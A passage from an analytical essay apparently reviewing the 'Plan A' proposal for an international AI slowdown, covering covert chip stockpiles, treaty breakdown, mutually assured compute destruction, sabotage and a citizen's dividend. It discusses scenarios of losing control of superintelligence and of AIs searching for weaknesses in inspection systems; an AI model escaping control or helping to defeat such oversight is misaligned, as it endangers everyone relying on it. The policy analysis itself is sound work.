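Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that anyone who believes a tiny cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that today's largest projects could do so much sooner, probably within a few months. So if covert projects are very dangerous, an unregulated race is even more dangerous. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it does not make the deal safe. If a method efficient enough for a tiny cluster appeared several years after the signing, a covert project could use it while legal developers were forbidden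 to.

Even gradual algorithmic progress would make covert projects harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous project needs 500,000 H100-equivalents today, and satellites might miss a site with fewer than 10,000. Algorithmic progress at its usual speed would cut the requirement to 10,000 in under four years, and at half that speed in about seven. After that, governments would have to rely mostly on informers and on records of who bought the chips.

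Better hardware could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects computers based on analogue physical processes to become at least a million times as efficient as today's, and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. Such a machine might run one of today's leading models on about 20 watts. This forecast is speculative, and the reader acknowledges that it depends on scaling up laboratory examples. A covert project would benefit only if it could obtain the new hardware, since chips hidden in 2029 would not become more efficient. To prevent this, governments would have to extend the tracking of new chips to any new kind of computer before its makers sold many.

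### Would the hidden chips wear out?

The commenter who favours dismantling thinks AI chips last about five years. If that is the average life and chips fail at a steady rate, about 18% of the remaining chips would fail each year. Of 500,000 chips, about 68,000 would still work after ten years.

The effect depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve at half the usual speed, losses on that scale would lengthen the covert project's wait from about ten years to fifteen. At a tenth of the usual speed, chips would fail faster than better methods could make up for the losses, and the project would never catch up without outside help. These estimates depend on the five-year figure, which is one commenter's impression.

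The hidden stock of chips might also shrink because of the people involved in hiding it. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that new leaders and staff would keep joining a secret programme, and any of them could change their minds or leak. Officials might be tempted to sell the chips to a government buy-back scheme. Leaks and sales would both become more likely if society came to regard hiding chips as outrageous.

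### Covert projects under a shutdown

A covert project would probably progress more slowly under Plan S's shutdown than under Plan A, because the shutdown would deny it most of the published research. One Plan A author guesses that the project's methods would improve ten- to a hundredfold in about ten years under Plan S, compared with 243-fold under Plan A if public research went at half the usual speed.

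A covert project would also have much weaker competition under a shutdown than under Plan A. Registered compute keeps growing under Plan A, and a tenfold increase would reduce the share held by the scenario's covert project from 0.25% of the world total to 0.025%. Legal developers would also have millions of expert-level AIs to help defend against whatever the project built. Under a shutdown that left existing chips in place, the project's share would stay at 0.25%. If governments destroyed 99% of the world's 200 million chips but missed the project's 500,000, it would hold a quarter of the 2 million that remained.

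A long shutdown also gives the project more time. Kokotajlo thinks a small hidden cluster would pose little threat for a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades. Searchers would also have decades to find it, and any new data centre would stand out more once the world had stopped building them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the yearly chance of detection stays high after the first intense search, when governments may be less alarmed and intelligence agencies may have other priorities.

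Plan A predicts that AI will improve the search. One author says that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect secret material without revealing it. The author thinks governments would very probably find a project of that size even without these tools, but is less sure of this. In another comment, the team estimates about a two-thirds chance of such lie detectors if AI development pauses at the level of top experts, and says that the case for Plan A does not particularly depend on them.

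A shutdown would give up much of this help, since today's models may not be able to invent the tools. But Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. A government could presumably use them to test officials' loyalty, for example, as well as to ask about hidden chips. Plan A still favours developing the detectors if the research is open enough that no single government controls the technology.

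## What happens if the agreement breaks down

A government could also leave Plan A openly, expelling the inspectors and racing again with all the chips it had added since the signing. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years (Friedman gives the figure as 48%). One Plan A author thinks a collapse would usually turn out slightly better than a covert project overtaking the deal, but considers collapse the bigger danger because they put the risk from covert projects at only 20%.

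A 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year if the risk is the same every year. In the follow-up to *Plan A*, the team asks for more serious research into how often past agreements failed and how Plan A differs from them.

### The treaty record

The closest precedents are agreements on nuclear weapons. Bricker (2026), in *Nuclear Arms Control Topic Report*, writes that arms control does not make adversaries trustworthy but gives their rivalry limits and predictable channels of communication. Plan A has much the same purpose. The best-known agreements lasted as follows:

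| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, on missile defences | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired, and New START followed 14 months later |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired without a successor |
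| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

The team's 50% estimate includes serious weakening as well as collapse. For collapse alone, 50% would look pessimistic, since only the Iran deal collapsed within ten years. New START's on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. If the loss of inspections counts as serious weakening, two of the five agreements (40%) collapsed or seriously weakened within ten years, and five cases are too few to distinguish that rate from 50%.

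The way New START ended may be more useful to study than how long it lasted. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 launchers, and according to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), it also provided for inspections, data exchanges and a joint commission to resolve disputes. In 2021 the two countries extended it by five years at the last minute. With three of those years left, Ed Ifft, writing for the Hoover Institution, warned that they might waste the time they had to negotiate a replacement, and they did. Vladimir Putin then offered to respect the main limits for another year. Trump declined and called for a wider agreement including China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

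Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) blames the war in Ukraine and American concern that China's nuclear build-up had left the US arsenal too small. A treaty between two countries had become less attractive because a third was catching up. Plan A would deliberately create the same situation by letting other countries reach the frontier. In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China own 45% of the world's compute by 2040.

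An election can end an international agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Plan A would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had run about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, governments restricted compute for several years without learning much about alignment, and then a new American administration lifted the restrictions. The players then raced to superintelligence and lost control of it.

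When a nuclear treaty ends, the balance of power usually changes slowly. The United States could now load stored warheads onto its existing missiles, and the Belfer Center calculates that a few hundred would be enough to aim two at every Russian and Chinese missile silo. That would be a serious change, but it would add only a few hundred warheads to 1,550. By contrast, the stock of AI chips could grow a hundredfold or more during a slowdown.

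### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates. The citizens build huge structures to help them study and guide the fire, but build them out of dry tinder. If they lose control, the fire will burn through the city much faster than it would have before.

Plan A adds compute so that developers can use safer but less efficient AI, but this extra compute could make a breakdown more dangerous. Using the team's growth rates, Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040.

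Consider an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year with the chips available at the signing. If the team's sixfold change in speed for each tenfold change in compute also holds for increases, ten times as much compute would shorten it to 365 ÷ 6, or 61 days. A hundred times as much would shorten it to 365 ÷ 36, or ten days. The table also gives the results for both ends of the team's 80% confidence interval:

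| Compute compared with the signing | 3.5 times faster per tenfold increase | 6 times faster | 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 104 days | 61 days | 46 days |
| 100 times | 30 days | 10 days | 6 days |
| 10,000 times | 2.4 days | 7 hours | 2 hours |

The bottom row is not very reliable, because it applies the same factor four times and some parts of research may not speed up with more chips. Kokotajlo's own rough guess is that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033.

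Even the tenfold case would make a large difference to safety. If researchers noticed a worrying sign at the start and needed three months to investigate it, they would finish with nine months to spare in a year-long explosion, but a month too late in a 61-day one.

New methods, as well as chips, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities if the agreement broke down. Companies would publish their methods, including any that governments then banned as too dangerous to use, so a country that left the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson worries that each might be tempted to start one first, for fear that someone else would.

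Whether this is a reason to reject Plan A depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing, a collapse always ends in catastrophe, and a deal that survives leaves a 5% risk. The total risk is then

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% = 52.5%

This is still lower than the 75% that the AI Futures Project estimates for going at full speed. But for someone who thinks the risk without a deal is only 10%, Plan A would do more harm than good if a collapse carried a risk above 15%. Davidson points out that such a person might expect a shortage of chips to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which case Plan A would supply the missing chips.

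### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's newer data centres if the agreement collapses. It suggests two ways to do this and recommends using both.

One option is to build a switch into the chips. American and Chinese chips would need regular coded messages from the other country's government to keep working, so either government could shut down its rival's chips by stopping the messages. This would work without violence, but politicians might suspect that the other side had found a way round it.

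Under the cruder method, each country would build its new data centres where it could not defend them against its rival. The United States would build in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build in Canada. If either country's troops advanced on the other's data centres, the staff there would destroy the chips before leaving.

The authors think distant sites would be more likely to cause a war than sites within a rival's reach. If neither country could easily take a site, they might fight over it, and one of them might capture it with the chips intact. Or they might both decide that destroying the sites was too much trouble, which would leave all the chips available for a new race. Sites at home could be even more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, China would have to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

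Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips that the other could not destroy. The reserves would roughly restore the balance that existed before the deal. Davidson gives these shares for the scenario:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserve stocks | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the countries destroyed everything except the reserves, the American advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. One of the authors suggests that the reserves could also hold safer technology developed during the deal, such as models that developers had sacrificed a lot to make safe, and chips that could run only those models.

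#### Would Mongolia and Canada agree?

Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations rather than as sovereign states. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that other countries could host the data centres instead, and that many would probably want to. A host might get money, part-ownership of the data centres and the ability to see what happens inside them. It would also be able to destroy the chips itself, which the United States and China might not like.

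Mongolia wants foreign data centres and is trying to attract them by promising that they will be safe from state interference. *Can Mongolia Support a 100MW AI Data Center?* (Ritz, 2026) quotes a draft law that would forbid the Mongolian authorities to inspect or seize a foreign data centre, or to suspend its operations. The draft makes an exception for international agreements, so Mongolia could still join Plan A, but it would then be offering investors nearly the opposite of what it offers now.

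Building at the necessary scale would also be hard. Ritz set out to study whether Mongolia could support a 100-megawatt data centre. Such a site could run about 77,000 H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. Even with new chips ten times as efficient, it would supply less than 0.4% of the world's compute at the start of 2029 in the scenario. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so cables to American customers would have to cross one of them. China could then disrupt the American data centres without sending troops or stopping the coded messages, even over a dispute unrelated to AI.

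### When would a government use the switch?

1a3orn thinks governments considering the deal would expect somebody to use the switch for reasons other than dangerous AI, because dangerous AI gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. Chinese leaders might fear a senile or unstable American president. American leaders might fear that China would destroy everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

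The reserve stocks complicate this last fear. China might lose less of its economy than the United States, but its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. China would come out ahead only if its factories were worth more in the conflict that followed than the American lead in AI.

False alarms are another problem. Some nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, so a government can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Because data centres next to a rival's border would not survive, Friedman argues that their owners would be under pressure to use them before they were destroyed, and that this could encourage sabotage, seizure or a first strike.

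Kokotajlo answers that a country that destroyed a rival's chips would lose its own, so no government would do it over a tariff. In a lesser dispute, it would use ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs of its own or a refusal to invite the other country to the Olympics. The switch would be a last resort against something worse than losing its chips, such as a project that seemed about to leave every other country powerless.

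#### Too costly to use

Fear of heavy losses might also stop a government from using the switch when it should. Davidson considers this the most serious weakness. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, if the United States broke the deal, China would not destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

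Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destroying the American data centres might not help China win, since the United States would already be ahead, might have copied its new models to a safe place, and would have ten times as much compute in reserve. To choose to attack, China would have to care more about stopping an uncontrolled AI than about its position in the race.

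The threat would also become less believable over time. Let H be the harm if the rival's project goes wrong, p the chance that it does, and D the loss from giving up one's own data centres. Destroying the rival's chips is worthwhile if pH > D, or

p > D/H

Suppose D is 2% of H in the early years. A government would then act on any risk above 2%. If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that D rose to 20% of H, that threshold would rise to 20%. These percentages are invented, but Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would start out large and keep growing. The world would therefore have the most tinder when governments were least willing to destroy it.

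Destroying data centres would not be enough by then either, because a country with advanced chip factories and billions of robots could quickly build more. Plan A would therefore put the factories and robots in special zones that the rival could also destroy. Davidson calculates that a collapse of the agreement would then mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger opposition to this arrangement.

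Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how a government might break the agreement, betting that the others wouldn't enforce it. In his scenario, the deal has gone reasonably well for several years and alignment research has made real progress when a new American president who favours AI lets companies begin an intelligence explosion. Other governments are nervous, but they don't think the danger justifies wrecking their economies, so they hope for the best. He thinks this would still be much better than today's race, because the world would have had years to study the problem and would have judged the remaining risk to be fairly low.

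That judgement could be wrong, and Kokotajlo says his main worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Without Plan A, they would have less information but perhaps a year to discover the mistake, rather than the weeks they might have with the extra compute.

#### Acting in time

Governments would also have to notice the violation quickly. If an intelligence explosion took ten days, taking three days to detect it and three more to decide what to do would use up more than half that time. Davidson also fears that a country planning to break the deal could first set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, so he proposes that every country train its AIs to refuse such work. Kokotajlo relies on total research transparency, which would let rival companies and foreign governments watch the research logs as they appeared, whereas an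 auditor might visit only once a month. This would help against a company that openly started something dangerous, but less against a government that had learned to falsify the logs.

A government might also secretly disable the switches in its chips and send troops to defend its sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. The arrangement is harder to make work with more than two leading countries. If Europe caught up, it might put some data centres near the United States and others near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could instead start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop it.

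To overcome hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop an attack that began with a false alarm. It would also require governments to trust AI with such a decision well before 2040, when they first do so in the scenario.

If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be in a much stronger position than it is now, with more compute and access to all the published methods. Davidson thinks China might well win the new race and that this would probably produce a global dictator. He still considers this danger smaller than the risk of AI takeover that Plan A would reduce.

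### Adding less tinder

Davidson leans towards a deal much like Plan A*, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If this deal broke down, countries would need time to build the chips for a faster race.

Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, given the drawbacks for safety research and the help to covert projects. His main reason for starting with methods is that governments could change course later. If they couldn't make the new methods safe, they could start building chips. A government that began with chips and later found it couldn't rely on the switches would have to destroy enormously valuable property, and the owners would fight to keep it.

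Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with this version and that Davidson's concerns were real. He prefers the original partly because governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget a method. He also expects most of the danger to come from new kinds of AI rather than from more copies of familiar ones. Davidson is right that adding chips later is easier than removing them, but a government that began with methods could not undo that choice.

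### Sabotage and military strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of the deal and the switches, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The sabotage might begin with secret cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres. Supporters want governments to get better at sabotage and to tell rivals in advance which actions would provoke which response. They hope fear of sabotage will slow the race and lead to at least tacit agreement on what each side may build.

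This threat is more credible than Plan A's in one respect, because a country could carry it out without automatically losing its own data centres. A cyberattack that spoiled a single training run would also be a much smaller step than destroying a large part of two economies. But the targets would mostly be on the rival's territory, where an attack is more likely to start a war.

1a3orn's objection to Plan A about the missing signal applies even more strongly if the agreement breaks down. Under Plan A, governments could at least read each other's research before deciding whether it was dangerous. Without a deal, they would depend on spies and whatever their rivals chose to disclose. A government might mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance and attack without good reason, or wait for proof and attack too late.

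The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme show how hard it can be to stop a determined government by force. American bombers and submarines struck three nuclear sites in 2025, according to GoTranscript's *Tripolar Nuclear Risks Rise as New START Ends*. In November 2026, Perry World House wrote that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away the programme had not yet succeeded. Large data centres are easier to hit than underground enrichment plants, but a government that expected strikes could put its data centres underground too, as China does with the covert project in Plan A's scenario.

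#### Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI agreement would give such attacks a basis in a treaty. The main advantage over sabotage without a treaty is that governments would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden. They could point to a training run above 10^24 FLOP, for example, instead of arguing about whether a project was a bid for dominance. Such a violation would still be less clear than a missile launch, because inspectors would have to find the run and show how large it was.

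Article XII would be most useful against a smaller country or a company, since the United States and China would both want to stop a new competitor. It would be much weaker against either of them. The accused country could use its seat on the Executive Council to block a recommendation to act, and the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments failed to enforce even though Germany had no nuclear weapons.

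Scher and colleagues hope that inspections and the threat of force would make strikes unnecessary. Under their treaty, companies could not build up AI on the same scale as under Plan A, so there would be less to destroy, and a government could attack an illegal data centre without giving up most of its own economy. But if the violator were China or the United States, a strike could start a nuclear war, and a government might decide that stopping an uncertain danger from AI was not worth that risk.

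## How the gains would be shared

Voters have more reason to keep an agreement that pays them. Under Plan A, AI takes over most paid work, and Buteau, a commentator on the scenario, expects the deal to fail politically if the public bears the disruption while a few firms keep the profits. Plan A therefore offers Americans the citizen's dividend. Foreign governments that join would get access to AI, data centres on their own territory and a share of the money. American voters could punish a president who cut their dividend, but Kenyan voters could not punish a US president for cutting Kenya's share.

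### Jobs and the dividend

In the scenario, AI takes over desk work first, and physical work follows once factories can make enough robots. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, by 2033 the scenario has 60 million AI agents working around the clock at 20 times human speed. If each agent were otherwise as capable as a person, they would do the work of about 5 billion people on a 40-hour week, or about 30 times the number of Americans who now have jobs. By 2036–37, 8% of Americans have paid work, compared with nearly half today, so about five in six jobs have disappeared.

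The money for the dividend comes from a system of tradable permits, usually called cap-and-trade. Governments limit the number of AI chips and robots, auction permits to own them, and let companies trade the permits. Because demand exceeds the limit, the permits become expensive. Most of the fees go to American adults.

In the scenario, the United States can have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Permits for all the robots would raise $16 trillion, before counting any chip permits. That would cover the scenario's first dividend, which would cost $12.2 trillion at $45,000 for each of about 270 million adults. The permit price is plausible if robots can replace people. A robot that replaced three shift workers, each costing $70,000 a year, would save its owner $210,000 in the first year.

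*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes cap-and-trade for AI, but its aim is to reward efficient use of computing, which would save energy and help universities and smaller companies compete. Plan A uses the permits to slow growth and raise money.

### Do the numbers add up?

Alexander's figures in *Introducing Plan A* differ from those that Benzinga takes from the scenario itself:

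| Year | Alexander, per person | Scenario, per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | – | $45,000 |
| 2033 | $25,000 | – |
| 2035 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| 2040 | – | $10 million |

Alexander's first payment would cost $8.5 trillion a year for 340 million people, more than the US government now spends in total. By 2035 the cost would be $544 trillion, more than four times the world's current annual output.

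Economic growth cannot explain such a rise. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold, so the dividend's share of output would have to rise 16-fold. For that share to stay below 100% in 2035, it must be below one sixteenth in 2033. American output in 2033 would then have to exceed 16 × $8.5 trillion, or $136 trillion, which is more than four times its present level.

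Alexander gives two reasons for the steep rise. The first is that the dividend rises with compute, which grows faster than the rest of the economy. In the scenario, production of chips and robots can grow fourfold each year, which would raise a $25,000 dividend to $400,000 in two years. This first reason leaves a further fourfold increase unexplained.

The second reason is falling prices. Alexander adjusts all the amounts for "extreme deflation", and the results depend heavily on how he does so. Suppose someone spends $15,000 on rent, which hasn't changed, and $15,000 on goods that robots now make for 1% of the old price. Those goods would once have cost $1.5 million, so at the old prices this person has an income of just over $1.5 million, but they still can't afford a better flat. Official statistics would show much less growth, because they give a product less weight as people spend a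 smaller part of their income on it.

The $1.6 million figure therefore makes sense only as the value of a great many cheap goods at their former prices, not as a share of output in the ordinary sense.

The scenario's own figures are more plausible. From 2032 to 2040 the dividend grows 222-fold, slightly less than the 256-fold growth of an economy that doubles every year. The dividend would be hardest to fund in the early years, because it grows 22-fold by 2035 while output grows at most eightfold. If American output were $60 trillion in 2032, about twice today's, the dividend would equal 20% of output that year, 56% in 2035 and 18% in 2040. Permit fees would have to capture more than half of national income at the peak, but the dividend would not exceed what the country produced.

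### Would the economy grow that fast?

All these sums depend on economic growth far faster than any country has ever achieved. Windfall Trust's newsletter *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* puts growth in the scenario at 50% in 2032, and 80,000 Hours says it then rises to about 85%. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

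Kokotajlo argues that AI and robots amount to a new population of workers. The human population grows by at most a percent or two a year, but this one could double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Once machines do most of the work, the whole economy grows roughly as fast as the machine workforce.

Economists have a standard way to write this down. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, then

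growth rate = sA − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, people reinvest 70% of it and 10% of the machines wear out, the economy grows 60% a year.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research on this question and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Wages themselves could rise or fall.

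Today a dollar of American buildings and equipment goes with only about 30 cents of output a year. By the formula, the economy could not grow 30% a year at that rate even if people reinvested everything. The scenario requires machines that pay for themselves in months. A $20,000 robot that did $60,000 of work a year would meet that requirement, but a power station or a chip factory takes years to recover its cost.

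#### The tasks that AI cannot do

The main argument against such growth is that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, call these tasks weak links. They argue that even if machines do most tasks and improve rapidly, output depends on the tasks people still do.

Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of each task, and people now spend 10% of their working time on tasks that AI will never do. If AI takes over the rest, everyone can move to the remaining tasks, and output can rise at most tenfold. For output to rise 200-fold, those tasks would have to take up at most 0.5% of working time today. Output could rise further if people accept less of those tasks, for example by watching a recorded lecture instead of having a teacher.

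In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey reports that Jones and Tonetti's model forecasts output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects that the model has little to do with AI in particular, since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation proceeds.

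In simulations by Epoch AI, the world economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth becomes explosive only near full automation. This still happens when the researchers account for cautious investors and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs.

The Windfall Trust points out that Plan A's economic model assumes that the tasks people want a human to do contribute almost nothing to output. If customers would pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or waiter, growth would be slower and more than 8% of Americans would still have work.

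#### Slow adoption

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth will reach 50% in 2032. He thinks the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal and part of how businesses work. The AI Futures Project responds in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that Krier doesn't engage with its arguments for explosive growth. One author adds in the comments that rapid growth follows once AI can run the whole supply chain for robots and chips.

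In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who installs AI systems for a living makes a point similar to Krier's. The commenter says that more capable models have so far created more work for the people who fit them into businesses, because liability, purchasing rules and unwritten knowledge remain when models improve. AI that could do every job would also do this work, but it could not make courts or regulators decide faster.

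Published forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, which would multiply output about fivefold in a decade. Forecasters disagree partly about how capable AI will become. Economists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance that, by 2030, AI will outperform all software engineers and robots will be able to do every task in an automated factory.

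Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, writes that the scenario's economic argument is weak even if one accepts its technology, which makes him wonder about the policies built on it. Zvi also finds the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan does not depend on them.

Zvi is right about the early dividend. If American output grew 18% a year from today's level of roughly $31 trillion, Alexander's first payment of $25,000 would cost about 9% of output in 2033. If output grew 2% a year, the payment would cost 24%, which is more than all federal taxes now raise. A million dollars each would be unaffordable in either case. Slower growth would usually mean fewer people had lost their jobs, so the government would also need less money.

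The worrying case is heavy job losses with little growth. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asks who will buy the extra output if AI takes most jobs and wages collapse. Companies that expect weak demand may stop investing, and the economy could shrink despite being able to produce more than ever. A dividend would help by giving customers money to spend, but the government would have to introduce it before permit fees grew large.

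### The cap on growth

In the scenario, governments decide the economy is growing too fast and use the same permits that fund the dividend to limit growth to roughly one doubling a year.

They are mainly worried about the balance of power. Alexander's example is an American economy that grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. The American economy multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese one by 2, so after ten years the ratio between them has changed by

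(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 = 9.3

Two countries that started equal would end with one about nine times as large as the other, and able to crush it.

A cap prevents this only if both countries can reach it. If the United States doubled its output every year while China's grew by 80% a year, the ratio of American to Chinese output would still almost triple in ten years. To keep the balance, governments would have to lower the cap to the slower country's rate or help that country catch up.

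Countries would also have to agree on how many permits each one gets. Allocating permits by population would give China about four times as many as the United States. Allocating them by the number of robots each country already had would also favor China, which leads in industrial robots. A trade that gave the United States more chips and China more robots might work. But American politicians would also disagree among themselves, since some would want few robots to protect jobs and others would want many to create wealth.

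The governments also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all the members can monitor. Inspectors can watch a few industrial areas more easily than a whole country, which matters because technology that cures cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon. Alexander adds that the zones spare people from living next to a 200-storey factory.

The robot cap may come too late for workers. One favourable reviewer of the scenario expects a large shock to employment in 2031, a year before the cap and the first dividend. The reviewer would keep robots out of the original deal, because negotiating over them could delay the limits on AI.

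### Other ways to share the money

Several politicians and AI companies now have their own proposals for sharing the gains, none of which requires an agreement with China.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. As Fortune (2026) reports, the company also wants to move taxes from wages to corporate income and capital gains, and suggests a levy on automated labour. It argues that taxes on wages pay for Social Security and other programmes, which would lose their funding just as more people needed them.

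Under Anthropic's proposal, as the Windfall Trust explains, the government would do more as unemployment rose. With unemployment near today's 5%, it would set up investment accounts for citizens and insure workers against a fall in wages. At 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, it would introduce something close to a universal basic income and pay for it with taxes on consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

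The Windfall Trust criticises using unemployment as the measure, because people who give up looking for work, or never find a first job, do not count as unemployed. In Plan A's scenario, where hardly anybody expects to work, the official unemployment rate might be low.

Donald Trump has said he is exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that "pieces could be given" to the public, according to Saunders in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the administration 5% of the company.

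Stakes of this kind are small compared with Plan A's dividend. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, enough for a single payment of about $150 to each American. If the government took half of an industry worth $5 trillion and paid out 4% of its holding every year, each person would get about $300 a year. The payments could become large if AI companies grew as much as their investors hope.

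Under Plan A, however, shares in AI companies might be the wrong asset to own. The AI Futures Project expects total research transparency to cut the companies' profits dramatically, though it still expects them to be the biggest winners. More of the value would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, and the government could collect some of that value directly through permits.

Nobody yet knows which of these futures to plan for. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) compared several combinations of faster growth, job loss and inequality, and concluded that policies that work reasonably well in all of them would be especially valuable. A public fund that starts small would meet that test better than a dividend that needs 50% annual growth.

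### Who would enact the dividend?

Redistribution is popular in general terms. In a July 2026 survey, most Americans supported forcing AI companies to put half of their stock into a public fund (Landymore, 2026, *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*).

Plans to share the gains from AI face well-funded opposition. Political groups funded by the AI industry were already spending heavily to defeat Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, when he proposed an "AI dividend" in April, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The US government has also done little to prepare. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but largely leaves that possibility out of its analysis.

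Alexander admits that readers may doubt there would be enough political will. In the scenario, it comes from AI forecasters that are so reliable that voters and politicians trust them, and that warn convincingly of mass poverty if nothing changes. This seems optimistic, since people often reject accurate forecasts that go against their interests. A simpler argument is that most voters would gain from the dividend and would still be able to vote when the first large job losses came.

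#### Would it last?

A government could reduce the dividend once people depend on it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he was allowed to. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and most had other income.

Citizens without jobs could not strike, and Kokotajlo fears that the government would have less reason to care about them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have drawn attention away from such political and economic dangers.

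Epoch AI compares ways to give people more control than a cash payment does. A public fund could vote its shares on citizens' behalf, or citizens could own shares themselves. The most extreme option is to give citizens particular machines, each with an off switch that its owner controls. If a government cheated millions of these owners, they could shut down its factories.

Plan A gives switches of that kind to the American and Chinese governments but not to their citizens. It relies instead on public research, reliable AI advice and perhaps lie detectors, which voters could demand that politicians use. These would help people notice that a government planned to cut the dividend. To stop the cut, they would still need fair elections, or officials and soldiers who refused to carry it out.

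Tying everyone's income to the number of chips would also give every voter a reason to want more of them, even when fewer would be safer. Permit fees would give the government the same incentive. If the deal collapsed and each side destroyed the other's newer data centres, most of the dividend would be lost. Voters would therefore have a strong reason to keep the deal, but also to oppose using the switches when another country broke it.

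### Sharing between countries

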